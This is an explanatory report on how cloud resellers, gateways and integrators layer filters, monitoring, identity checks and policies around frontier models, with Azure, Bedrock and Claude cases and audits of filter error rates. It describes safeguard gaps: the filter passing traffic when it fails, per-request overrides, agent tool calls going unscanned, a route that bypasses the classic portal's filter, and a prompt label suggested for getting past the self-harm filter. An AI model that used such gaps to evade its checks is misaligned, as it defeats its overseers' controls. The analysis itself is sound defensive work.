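# Safety layers that cloud resellers, gateways and integrators add around frontier AI models

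## The companies between a model's developer and its user

Many organisations that use a frontier AI model, one of the most capable available, never deal with the company that trained it. They buy access from a cloud platform, send their requests through a gateway, or use a product that another company has built on the model. Each of these companies can add its own safety measures to those the developer has already applied. It can block certain requests, monitor for misuse, check who is asking, and set contract terms on what the model may do. The developer insists on some of these measures and has no say in others.

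Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of the revenue of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. These figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's filing for a stock listing.

### Who is in the chain

The developer, which some contracts and manuals call the "model provider", trains the model. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4.1. A reseller, usually a cloud platform, sells access to another company's model. Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Claude to businesses through its Bedrock service, as Fortune (2026) reported. A gateway is software or a service that receives requests, applies rules to them and passes them on to one or more models. Keio University Hospital in Tokyo runs one called LiteLLM. An integrator builds someone else's model into a product or a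 client's system. One example is Cognition, which sells an AI software engineer to other companies. It is among several integrators with statements in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), which announced a new monitoring scheme. Resellers, gateway operators and integrators are all intermediaries.

The parties furthest from the developer are the customer, the organisation that buys access, and the end user, the person who types the request. Duke University Health System in North Carolina is a customer, and its doctors and nurses are end users. Over eleven months, 2,635 of them used Scout, a tool that searches and summarises a patient's record, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

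Organisations often hold more than one role. Duke built Scout itself, so it acts as both integrator and customer. Google resells Claude and develops the competing Gemini models. EU law divides the chain differently, into "providers" and "deployers".

### One request, from a hospital to a model and back

*EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes how a request travels from a hospital to a model. The researchers connected GPT-4.1 to patient records at Keio's hospital and tested it on eight past cases. One task was to work out a patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function that doctors need when dosing antibiotics. The researchers' program sent the question to LiteLLM, a gateway inside the hospital's network, which forwarded it over an encrypted connection to the Azure OpenAI Service, where Microsoft hosts the model.

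GPT-4.1 did not have the patient's data, so its first output was a request for the patient's weight. Hospital software looked the weight up in a daily copy of the records and sent it back along the same path. In one run, the model then requested blood results, received no creatinine result for that day, tried again with a wider date range, used a calculator tool and returned 113.6. Answering one question took several exchanges along the chain, and a check on the opening question alone would have missed the patient data sent in later exchanges, which was much of the total.

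In another run on the same patient, the model stopped after the blood results, without a creatinine value, and wrongly returned 21.5, the example figure the researchers had put in the prompt to show the answer's format. A filter for violent or hateful text would not catch that error. Someone has to compare the answer with the patient's record, which the hospital holds.

The app is the first place where anyone can interfere, and its operator controls nearly everything. When Duke launched Scout for 8,306 staff accounts in July 2026, it blocked access until each account holder completed a short course. An app's operator can also alter a request through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the app sends with whatever the user types. After Duke's clinicians found that the model sometimes added up drug doses incorrectly, the hospital added a ban on dose calculations to Scout's system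 prompt. Duke also stores prompts and answers in a security log that its staff can search.

The gateway comes next. Keio's has few functions. Masayoshi and colleagues used LiteLLM to give different models one interface, to manage users and to count tokens, the units of text by which cloud companies bill. Stanford Health Care's gateway does more. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes how all model calls from ChatEHR, the hospital's record-search tool, pass through a server that the hospital runs itself. The server handles authorisation, logging and monitoring for every developer's models. The design in *IT Infrastructure and Security* adds a filter for patient data, a limit on the rate of requests, and separate rules for each model, so that clinicians may use a model that researchers may not. A gateway with all these functions can read, store, alter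 and block everything that passes through it.

The cloud platform that hosts a model can also screen, store or alter customers' traffic. Microsoft runs a content filter around the models it hosts. Its threat-detection product, Defender for AI, also raised alerts during Duke's security review on jailbreak attempts, prompts that the testers had written to get round the safeguards. According to the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may reject a request when it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps for up to 30 days any traffic that its classifiers have flagged. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the flagged part. Some customers have exemptions. Customers can also have sensitive information redacted with Bedrock Guardrails, an optional tool that AWS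 recommends in *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*.

The model itself may refuse a request that reaches it, but its developer may never see the exchange. AWS runs Bedrock's models in accounts that it owns and developers cannot access. Fable 5 was an exception at its launch in June 2026, when Bedrock customers had to agree to send prompts and answers to Anthropic (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026). AWS now keeps that data and does not pass it on.

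The answer then travels back through the same hands, and each company gets a second chance to act on it.

### Five kinds of safeguard

Developers train models to refuse some requests before anyone sells them, and every copy keeps that training. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* gives the example of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its designers want. An intermediary that wants different behaviour can choose another model, add instructions or, where the platform permits it, fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). But it cannot tell why a user is asking any better than the developer could. AWS warns public-sector customers that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from the legitimate needs of users such as police analysts who review threats and health workers who process notes from crisis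 interventions.

A classifier is a smaller program that labels text. In an earlier version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS described one as an algorithm that takes in a model's inputs and outputs and assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. A classifier becomes a filter when it is combined with a rule, such as "block anything labelled violent with high confidence". A low confidence threshold in the rule catches more misuse but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that the filter blocks or flags. Every extra filter in the chain adds its own errors.

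Filters of this kind judge one exchange at a time, whereas cross-request monitoring examines many stored exchanges together. Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse consists of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. The logic is sound, but Anthropic published no figures with the argument to show how much misuse only this method catches. Monitoring over time needs some record, but banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention, which means nobody keeps prompts and answers after processing. Anthropic's proposed solution, which stores the record in the customer's own cloud account, entered public beta in November 2026, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

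Identity and account checks examine the person or organisation behind a request. At Stanford, ChatEHR uses the clinician's login from the record system, so the hospital knows who asked about which patient. A reseller usually knows only an account, an email address and who pays the bill. Developers also check organisations. On *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the sign-up page for the monitoring scheme, Anthropic asks applicants for details so that it can confirm their eligibility. These checks do little against a thief with a valid password, and Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

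Usage policies are the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of a model. People who build filters use these policies to decide what to look for, and a company can cite them as grounds for cutting a customer off, but a policy does not block any requests by itself.

All five kinds are open to more than one company, but the reach differs:

| Safeguard | Developer | Reseller | Gateway operator | Integrator or customer |
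|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Yes, before release | Only by fine-tuning | No | Only by fine-tuning, where the platform offers it |
| Classifiers | On traffic it receives | On all traffic it hosts | On all traffic it forwards | On its own app's traffic |
| Cross-request monitoring | Direct sales, plus whatever resellers pass on | Across all accounts on its platform | Across the apps behind the gateway | Across its own users |
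| Identity and account checks | Direct customers; eligibility for restricted models | Account holders | Logins and access keys | Individual people |
| Usage policies | Yes, often binding on resellers' customers | Yes | Yes | Yes, as house rules or terms of service |

Microsoft uses a different division, with four layers: the model, the platform's safety system, the application, and "positioning", which means teaching people what the system can and cannot do. Duke's compulsory course belongs in the positioning layer. Such training costs little and addresses mistakes that no filter is designed to catch, such as a doctor trusting a plausible but wrong dose.

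### Why an intermediary adds a layer of its own

Some intermediaries add safety layers to enforce their own policies. AWS has an Acceptable Use Policy for everything on its cloud, and it checks Bedrock traffic for breaches of both that policy and the model developers' policies.

Customers' rules are another source of safety layers. Wells Fargo, the American bank, asked to manage both the environment where logs are kept and their encryption keys, and Anthropic built its monitoring scheme around requests like this. Such a layer can benefit both seller and buyer, since the bank might not buy without it.

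American health-privacy rules require a hospital to sign a contract called a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient data on its behalf. Aptible, which sells a gateway to healthcare companies, offers a single agreement covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Bedrock. It also logs every prompt and answer and removes patients' identifying details. Customers buy the service for legal compliance and get the safety benefit as well.

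A developer can also make a layer a condition of sale. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has applied its retention rule for Fable to organisations that had zero data retention, including those that reach Claude through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Bedrock customers see AWS applying the rule, with its own storage and reviewers, but Anthropic required it. A customer who wants a layer removed needs to know where it came from, because AWS can waive its own policy but cannot, on its own authority, waive a developer's condition or a statute.

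### Three questions for every chain

When two companies' rules conflict, the stricter one prevails as a matter of engineering, because a request has to pass every check and any of them can block it. A reseller's filter can therefore block a use that the developer permits. But filters can be adjusted and contracts can include exceptions, so a large enough customer, especially a government, may get a rule relaxed that smaller buyers have to accept.

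It is less clear who can see misuse. Duke can link a strange prompt to a specific clinician and patient, but it can't see what happens at other hospitals. AWS can compare thousands of accounts without knowing who is using them. The developer probably understands the model's weaknesses best, but may receive no text from a reseller. In the earlier version of its abuse-detection page, AWS offered developers only anonymised classifier statistics. Even the customer may not see misuse, because AWS leaves Bedrock's customer logging off by default.

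An incident report is a notice from one party in the chain to another, or to a public authority, that a model or a product built on it has caused or nearly caused harm, that someone has misused it, or that a safeguard has failed. AWS has a procedure close to this for Bedrock. Its Trust & Safety team sends the customer an abuse report with the identifiers of a few suspect prompts. The customer should acknowledge the report within 24 hours, investigate, fix what needs fixing and report its findings, though it will have little to investigate if it never turned on logging. AWS may cut off access to Bedrock if the customer doesn't respond.

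AWS may also notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, when it finds apparent child abuse images. Duke added an error-reporting form to the Scout app after informal channels proved too slow, and the app's logs let the hospital trace which users a defect may have affected. Microsoft recommends that Azure customers prepare an incident response plan, open channels for complaints and block people who misuse their systems. A hospital could follow all of these recommendations without disclosing a serious failure to anyone outside it.

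## Microsoft's content filter around models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

Microsoft offers models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in Microsoft Foundry, the part of its Azure cloud where customers choose and run AI models. The models appear in one catalogue and on one Azure bill, but they don't all come with the same protections. Microsoft sells and runs the OpenAI and xAI models, under the label "Azure Direct Models" or "models sold by Azure", and adds its own filter and monitoring. Anthropic sells and runs Claude, while Microsoft supplies the account, the billing and the web address that receives requests.

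### How the filter treats a request to an OpenAI model

The filter is a group of classifiers that runs alongside the model and checks both the prompt and the answer. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In each category, the classifier assigns a severity of safe, low, medium or high. By default, Azure blocks anything rated medium or high.

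Microsoft publishes definitions of each level with sample sentences. Under self-harm, "safe" covers medical text and official statistics. "Low" covers a character in a novel who plans suicide, and also people who describe their own experience of self-harm or look for professional help. "Medium" covers requests for advice on how to hurt oneself, and "high" covers instructions for suicide or praise of it. One "low" sample is a plea for advice from someone who has thought of self-harm since a friend's suicide. The default setting lets that message reach the model, whereas a cruder filter would return an error.

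Microsoft counts history as a safe context in its violence category, yet it also rates historical references to genocide and the Holocaust as medium severity, even when the writer does not endorse the events. Read literally, the default filter would block ordinary questions in a history lesson. Microsoft trained and tested the four harm classifiers in eight languages, including English, German, Japanese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others.

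Other classifiers return a yes-or-no result. Detection of jailbreaks and of known copyrighted text or code is on by default, while detection of malicious instructions hidden inside documents is off. Any customer may switch these classifiers off, though Microsoft's copyright indemnity depends on keeping some of them on. It seems backwards that customers need permission to stop filtering violence but not to stop detecting jailbreaks, since a jailbreak is an attempt to defeat the model's own training. However, the harm classifiers still check a jailbroken model's output.

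The response a customer's software receives depends on whether the filter blocks the prompt or the answer. If the prompt exceeds the threshold, the request fails with an HTTP 400 (bad request) error labelled "content_filter". If the prompt passes but the answer does not, the request returns a success code (200), usually with no text, and gives "content_filter" as the reason the answer ended. In the many apps that stream answers as the model writes them, the user sees the text up to the point where the filter cuts it off. An app that checks only for errors will treat a blocked answer as complete.

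When the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response then carries a note that "the contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to check for. This design keeps a hospital's software working through a filter outage, but developers who don't check for the note may not notice that filtering has stopped.

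Customers can change the threshold, separately for each category and for prompts and answers:

| Setting | What Azure blocks | Who may choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | Low, medium and high | Any customer |
| Default | Medium and high | Any customer |
| Loosest without approval | High only | Any customer |
| Annotate only | Nothing, but the response carries the classifier's labels | Customers whom Microsoft has approved |
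| No filter | Nothing | Customers whom Microsoft has approved |

Annotate-only mode suits a customer that knows its users better than Microsoft does. The classifiers still run and return their ratings with the answer, but the customer chooses how its software handles them. For instance, a clinic could show a note about suicide risk to the doctor as usual and log the rating.

Few customers can get that approval. In June 2026 Microsoft restricted it to customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. *Configure content filters* adds that new customers cannot currently become "managed", Microsoft's term for those with an account team.

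Even so, the settings an administrator sees may not be the ones in force. A developer can name a different filter configuration in a request, and it replaces the usual one for that request unless the request includes an image. For agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, Microsoft says that the agent's own filter settings fully override the model's. If those settings omit tool calls, Azure does not scan what the agent sends to its tools or what comes back. The same documentation wrongly labels the "low" threshold least restrictive, although that threshold flags the most content, so an administrator who trusted the label would set the filter backwards.

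### Abuse monitoring, and when Microsoft's staff read prompts

Microsoft does not store prompts for filtering. A separate system, which it calls abuse monitoring, looks across requests for customers who repeatedly misuse the service. According to Microsoft, this system uses the classifiers' ratings to give each customer a score that rises with the amount and severity of harmful content and with signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts.

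When the score or a single rating raises a flag, Microsoft may sample the customer's prompts and answers for review. Another AI model normally checks whether the flag was right, and it stores nothing. Microsoft employees step in when the model's confidence is too low in a complicated case or the model is unavailable. They can open only exchanges that were flagged or are part of a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval and a secured workstation to do so. For systems deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees are located there. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend customers who do neither, or whose abuse is severe or recurring.

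Microsoft states that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI or any other developer of an Azure Direct Model. This protects customers' confidentiality, but it also prevents OpenAI from comparing suspicious activity on Azure with activity on its own service unless Microsoft shares information with it.

Microsoft is less clear than it used to be about how long it keeps the text that its staff may review. In September 2024, its privacy page said that Azure stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a customer pointed out that this sentence had disappeared, and a Microsoft employee replied that the 30-day limit still applied (Simon, 2025). The May 2026 version of the page gives no number. The old sentence may have stopped being accurate, because in November 2024 Microsoft added a description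 of AI review, which stores nothing. A forum reply is a poor substitute for a published limit, so a bank or hospital that needs one would be safer getting it in writing.

Customers with very sensitive data can apply for "modified abuse monitoring". The conditions are the same as for switching off the filter, but the form is separate. If Microsoft approves the application, it no longer stores the customer's prompts or has people read them. It may still scan prompts automatically as they arrive, and if it detects severe or recurring abuse, it may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. A customer can confirm that the exemption has taken effect by looking in the Azure portal for a "ContentLogging" attribute set to "false", which appears only when storage is off. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers, and it may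 set stricter conditions for some advanced models.

A customer's exemption might not cover features that Microsoft has released only as previews. Under the preview terms, authorised Microsoft employees can review data that its automated systems have flagged, unless the preview's documentation explicitly rules this out.

### The blocked medical transcripts

In November 2025 a software developer described on the same forum a case in which the filter was wrong and the customer could not turn it off (Müller, 2025, *Azure OpenAI*). His company already had transcription software running for doctors and was extending it to psychologists and psychiatrists, using OpenAI's models through Azure's Swiss data centre. The filter kept blocking routine phrases from clinical notes, such as "no self-injury intentions" and "patient reports past suicidal ideation". Psychiatrists have to record such findings,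 including the negative ones.

These phrases should have passed under Microsoft's own definitions, which rate medical text "safe" and a patient's account of past self-harm "low" at most, both below the default threshold. Müller had already loosened the filters for the other categories as far as Azure allowed and asked for an exception for self-harm. If he had also set self-harm to "high only", the loosest setting open to an ordinary customer, then the classifier rated a doctor's note that a patient had no intention of self-injury as severely as instructions for suicide.

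The refusals may instead have come from OpenAI's model, which can also decline requests. An HTTP 400 error labelled "content_filter" would suggest that Microsoft's filter blocked the request, while a polite written refusal would suggest that the model declined because of its training. Müller did not quote an error code, but he described particular phrases being reliably blocked, which fits a filter better. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff also attributed the blocks to the filter and called them false positives. She wrote that the filter is deliberately conservative about self-harm and cannot tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent.

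Her proposed remedies mostly moved the work back to the clinic. She suggested that Müller transcribe the session with Azure's speech service, have a clinician review the text, and send the language model only redacted or approved passages. But a clinician's approval doesn't change how the filter treats the text, and redaction takes the suicide assessment out of the AI-written note, so someone has to restore by hand the part of the record where an omission could matter most. She also suggested starting each note with a label identifying it as psychiatric and its author as an authenticated clinician, but warned that this was not guaranteed to bypass the filter. If it were, anyone could bypass the filter by typing the same label.

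The remaining option was a formal exemption. The moderator said that Microsoft's reviewers would look for a signed health-data agreement, identity checks on clinicians, patient consent records and full audit logs. She also wrote that Microsoft does not support removing self-harm protection entirely on general-purpose services. This seems to conflict with the documentation, under which an approved customer can switch off any of the four harm filters. Müller had already been told that support staff had forwarded his request, but he had seen no change. He warned that his company would have to move to another provider.

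One complaint isn't enough to show how often the filter makes this error. In this case, Müller's company knew that every user was a licensed clinician, which would have settled the matter, but only Microsoft could act on that information.

### Grok: a reseller that distrusts what it sells

Microsoft began offering Grok, the model family from Elon Musk's company xAI, in May 2025. Musk had marketed Grok as more candid than its rivals, and it was known for vulgar language and for answering questions that other models avoid. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft brings Grok AI to Azure*, Microsoft handled the billing for Grok 3 and gave it the same service guarantees as other models hosted on Azure.

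xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and Microsoft's red team, staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, tested it that month. The findings were "ugly", according to Çıtak (2025) in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, which relays a report by The Verge. Microsoft held back the full launch and gave the model to a few selected customers in a private preview. It had not always been this cautious. Earlier that year its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had hurried the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 onto the platform.

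That account was second-hand, but Microsoft soon published a similar one. When Grok 4 became more widely available in September 2025, Microsoft wrote in its catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), that its tests had found the model "less aligned" than the other Azure Direct models it had evaluated. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on tests of safety and resistance to jailbreaks. Microsoft told customers to add safety instructions to their system prompts, use its filtering service, Azure AI Content Safety, and run their own tests before deploying the model, since Grok might produce kinds of harm that the filter has no category for.

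Microsoft's more cheerful launch announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, described a month of work with xAI on responsible design and presented the filter, which was on by default, as an extra layer of protection. The catalogue entry makes the filter look more like a condition for selling the model at all.

In February 2026 Microsoft added Grok 4.1 Fast to the catalogue, again warning that the model might carry more risk than others on Azure. This time it also attached a safety prompt that customers cannot disable and must not try to bypass, according to a post on the company's blog, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026). Microsoft is stricter here than with OpenAI's text models, whose harm filters approved customers may turn off entirely.

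A safety prompt is a kind of system prompt, so unlike a filter, it works only to the extent that the model follows it. Microsoft had found Grok 4 comparatively weak against jailbreaks. If Grok 4.1 Fast shares that weakness, the prompt will be better at stopping accidental or half-hearted requests for explicit material than at stopping determined users. Moneypenny gave no figures for how much the prompt reduces the risk, and repeated the advice to use the separate filter as well.

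Microsoft's older *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a gap in that filter. It covers models deployed in the classic Foundry portal as "serverless" services, for which the customer pays per use and manages no machines. Customers can turn filtering off for these models, and the filter does not run at all if their software connects through any interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API. In June 2026, by contrast, Microsoft wrote that only approved customers could turn the filter off for Azure Direct Models, a group that includes Grok. The newer rule may not hold on the classic portal, so Microsoft suggests that customers check by sending a test prompt that should trigger the filter.

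Grok therefore has more restrictions on Azure than xAI built into the model. Microsoft decides what its Azure customers can get from Grok, regardless of what xAI filters on its own service, and xAI does not receive their prompts.

### Claude: Microsoft's platform, Anthropic's service

Claude had been in Foundry as a preview since late 2025 and became generally available on 29 June 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). Customers now have two hosting options, which Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* calls "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic operates Claude under both options, which differ in whose computers it runs on.

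Under the Azure option, Anthropic processes prompts and answers on Microsoft's infrastructure and stores any content it retains there. Customers can require that processing stay within the United States. Under the other option, everything runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, and data may leave Azure. Azure hosting is the default for models that support both options.

In November 2026 the newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models could run on either Azure or Anthropic's infrastructure, but every version of the most capable models, Fable and the more restricted Mythos, ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure. So did features such as file uploads and code execution. Anthropic said in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it aimed to make the two options equivalent over time. Until it does, a company that needs its data to stay on Azure cannot use Fable or Mythos.

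Anthropic is also the data processor under both options, which in data-protection law means it handles personal data on the customer's behalf and has legal duties over how it does so. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported from Microsoft's documentation that Anthropic also remains the seller and operator. Customers accept Anthropic's terms when they sign up. In documentation from April 2026, before Azure hosting began, Microsoft referred questions about data storage and harmful-content screening to Anthropic, and said it would share customers' contact details and usage volumes with Anthropic.

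Anthropic's safety systems flag suspicious exchanges and keep them for Anthropic to review. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* concluded in July 2026 that customers' data could leave Azure in such cases, even under the Azure option. According to Anthropic's more recent documentation, the flagged text stays in storage on Azure, though Anthropic still reviews it. Classifier scores, identifiers and billing records, which contain no prompts or answers, go to Anthropic's own systems.

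That was enough to keep some European buyers away. InfoQ quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids Anthropic's models in Foundry. It also quoted an engineer in the German market who found OpenAI's models on Azure much easier to get approved because Microsoft runs them. Part of the objection was that Claude had no European data zone, and Anthropic's November documentation still listed only global or US processing.

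Zero data retention addresses some of these worries, and Microsoft advertises it for sensitive work with Claude. Fable is the exception because Anthropic's retention rule also applies in Foundry. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is meant to reduce the conflict between that rule and zero data retention.

#### Does Microsoft's filter cover Claude?

Microsoft's documentation gives conflicting answers on whether Foundry filters Claude by default. An article for the classic portal says that Microsoft applies default safety settings to "all models" in Foundry except audio models, and a reader could fairly take that to include Claude. But in both December 2025 and May 2026, Microsoft's instructions for Claude told customers to set up content safety themselves because Foundry "doesn't provide built-in content filtering for Claude models" at deployment.

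The specific instructions are the better guide, and the rest of the documentation supports them. Elsewhere in it, Microsoft limits the filter to models "sold by Azure". In June 2026 Microsoft listed Claude under models from partners and the community, which its contracts treat as "Non-Microsoft Products". The explicit warning dates from before Azure hosted Claude, but nothing in either company's later account suggests that the move added the filter. Anthropic still describes a service that it operates with its own safety systems.

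In its launch announcement for Claude, Microsoft promised that Foundry's control software could block agents' rule-breaking responses before they reached users. This tool is for customers who build agents in Foundry and set rules for them, so it isn't evidence of a default filter around the model. A company that sends requests straight to Claude should assume that Microsoft screens none of them. If it wants Azure's harm categories applied, its own software has to call Azure AI Content Safety before and after each request.

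Claude still has Anthropic's own safeguards. In addition to training the model, Anthropic put classifiers around Fable 5 that may refuse requests on "dual-use" subjects, meaning those with both legitimate and dangerous applications. The customer then receives a successful response (code 200) marked "refusal" instead of an answer, and is not charged for the refused input.

### Whose rule prevails

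| Model on Azure | Who runs it | Filtering by default | Whose staff may read flagged prompts | Who can grant an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Microsoft | Microsoft's filter | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Grok | Microsoft | Microsoft's filter, plus a fixed safety prompt on Grok 4.1 Fast | Microsoft's | Microsoft, but not from the safety prompt |
| Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's safeguards only | Anthropic's | Anthropic |

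For OpenAI's models and Grok, Microsoft's rule applies wherever it is stricter, and its code of conduct sets the terms of use. But Microsoft can't loosen restrictions that come from a model's training, even when it exempts a customer from the filter. If Müller's company had received its exemption, the model might still have occasionally refused a request, and Microsoft's support staff could not have turned that off.

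Anthropic's usage policy binds customers who use Claude, and Anthropic alone decides who may use Mythos, even when the request comes through an Azure account. Customers can add a filter to make the restrictions stricter than Anthropic's, but Microsoft has no form for requesting looser ones.

The practical risk arises when a company switches models, for example by moving an app from an OpenAI model to Claude within the same Foundry project. The bill and login stay the same, but Microsoft's filter and any exemption Microsoft had granted no longer apply, and a different company may read flagged prompts. Software that checks for Azure's "content_filter" label will not detect Claude's "refusal" marker, so the app may show users a blank response when Claude declines to answer.

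## How well added filters work, alone and stacked

Researchers measure how often a filter errs by testing it on thousands of texts with known labels, since a single case, such as one company's blocked psychiatric notes, can't show an error rate. They calculate the share of harmless texts that the filter flags (false positives) and the share of harmful texts that it doesn't (misses). Each rate means little without the other, because a filter could avoid all misses by flagging every text.

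### An audit of the older moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial services that websites use to moderate comments, from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Jigsaw, which belongs to Google's parent company. Between March and August 2024 they sent the services five million queries, using texts from four research collections that each had roughly as many harmless items as hateful ones. The table gives the results for Amazon, Microsoft and Google on two of these collections. One has 50,000 longer comments, in which the hatred is explicit, and the other has 7,800 mostly short texts, in which the writer implies it through stereotypes or coded language.

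| Service | Explicit: harmless flagged | Explicit: hateful missed | Implied: harmless flagged | Implied: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |

Google's service missed almost no explicit abuse but flagged more than half of the harmless comments. All three services were much worse at catching implied hatred, though a language model wrote part of that test set, which may exaggerate the problem. On a set of 33,000 real-life texts, Amazon's service still missed 25% and Microsoft's missed 42%.

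Hartmann and colleagues also swapped the names of social groups in otherwise identical sentences and measured how much individual words changed each score. They concluded that the services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. The services also tended to flag texts that argued against hate speech or reclaimed a slur.

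Some of these errors come from the threshold, which the customer sets. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services' scores often ranked texts better than their yes-or-no verdicts suggested, so a website that tuned the threshold on its own comments might get better results than the table shows. The services are also older than the filters the same companies now sell for AI models, so the percentages don't apply to those filters.

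### Tests of the filters sold for AI models

Amazon sells a filter for AI models called Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft sells Azure AI Content Safety and Google sells Model Armor. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the first two and 17 other filters in *Poly-Guard*. They took rules from more than 150 policy documents, including the EU AI Act, bar associations' guidance and social networks' codes of conduct. They then had language models write requests that broke each rule and harmless requests on the same subjects, for a total of over 100,000.

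Bedrock's filter caught 27% of the harmful items in its worst field, breaches of the EU AI Act, and 80% in its best, cybersecurity. Azure's filter caught between 0% and 13%, depending on the field, but much of the test lies outside its purpose, since none of its four harm categories covers insider trading or forged court filings. That is a weaker excuse for the 13%, which comes from social media, although the networks' rules also cover problems outside those categories, such as misinformation and impersonation. Catch rates fall further when people deliberately disguise harmful requests, even for the strongest filters in the test.

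Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, found the same contrast between a lenient Azure and a strict Bedrock. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false positives. Azure scored 1 on three of five collections meant to test for overblocking, but 0.01 on one of five collections of attacks. Bedrock scored at least 0.78 on every attack collection, but 0.11 on a public set of ordinary chatbot prompts. If every prompt in that set was harmless, Bedrock blocked about 94% of them. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose own filters were tested and did well, so the comparison between Azure and Bedrock is more useful than the overall ranking.

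They argue that any gain in safety must reduce usability. That is plausible when an owner adjusts the threshold of a single filter, but a test by the security company Palo Alto Networks shows that it doesn't hold between products. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports the test, which the company's Unit 42 researchers ran before March 2025 on three large cloud platforms they did not name. They set every filter to its strictest level, kept the underlying model the same, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones.

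| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked on the way in | Malicious prompts blocked on the way in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 91% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 92% |

Platform 3 caught two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 and wrongly blocked 125 more harmless ones. Mathematics questions made up 95 of its 131 false positives. A customer would gain almost nothing from choosing Platform 3 over Platform 2, at least at these settings and on this sample.

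*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a study by GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and a local university, tested Model Armor, Azure and Bedrock on 1,341 texts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and on their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Averaged over the four languages, Model Armor had an F1 score of 69.5 out of 100, Azure 66.2 and Bedrock 21.5. Bedrock scored 66.5 in Singlish but less than 1 in Chinese and Tamil, so it must have flagged almost none of the harmful texts in those two languages. This looks more like missing language support than poor classification.

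Model Armor's small lead over Azure is weak evidence that it works better, because the researchers gathered some of the texts by searching for ones that fooled an earlier group of filters, including Azure's and Bedrock's but not Google's. The F1 scores are also hard to translate into error rates in everyday use. Since 76.6% of the texts were harmful, a filter that flagged every text would score about 87, above the average for the 13 systems tested.

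#### Amazon's "up to 88%"

Amazon's own figure is higher than most of these. Bedrock Guardrails helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* gives the same figure for detecting toxic content.

The 88% is a catch rate, not a miss rate, and "up to" makes it a best case. AWS doesn't publish the test set, sample size or filter setting behind it. It also gives no false-positive rate, so customers can't tell how many legitimate requests the filter blocked to reach that figure. Kang and colleagues' range of 27% to 80% doesn't refute the claim, because they tested only text and included many subjects that people wouldn't call toxic. But it suggests that a bank or law firm worried about fraud should expect a catch rate well below 88%.

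### The arithmetic of two filters

The usual argument for stacking filters is that no single technique is reliable enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this argument to AI safety in general, using the engineering term "defence in depth".

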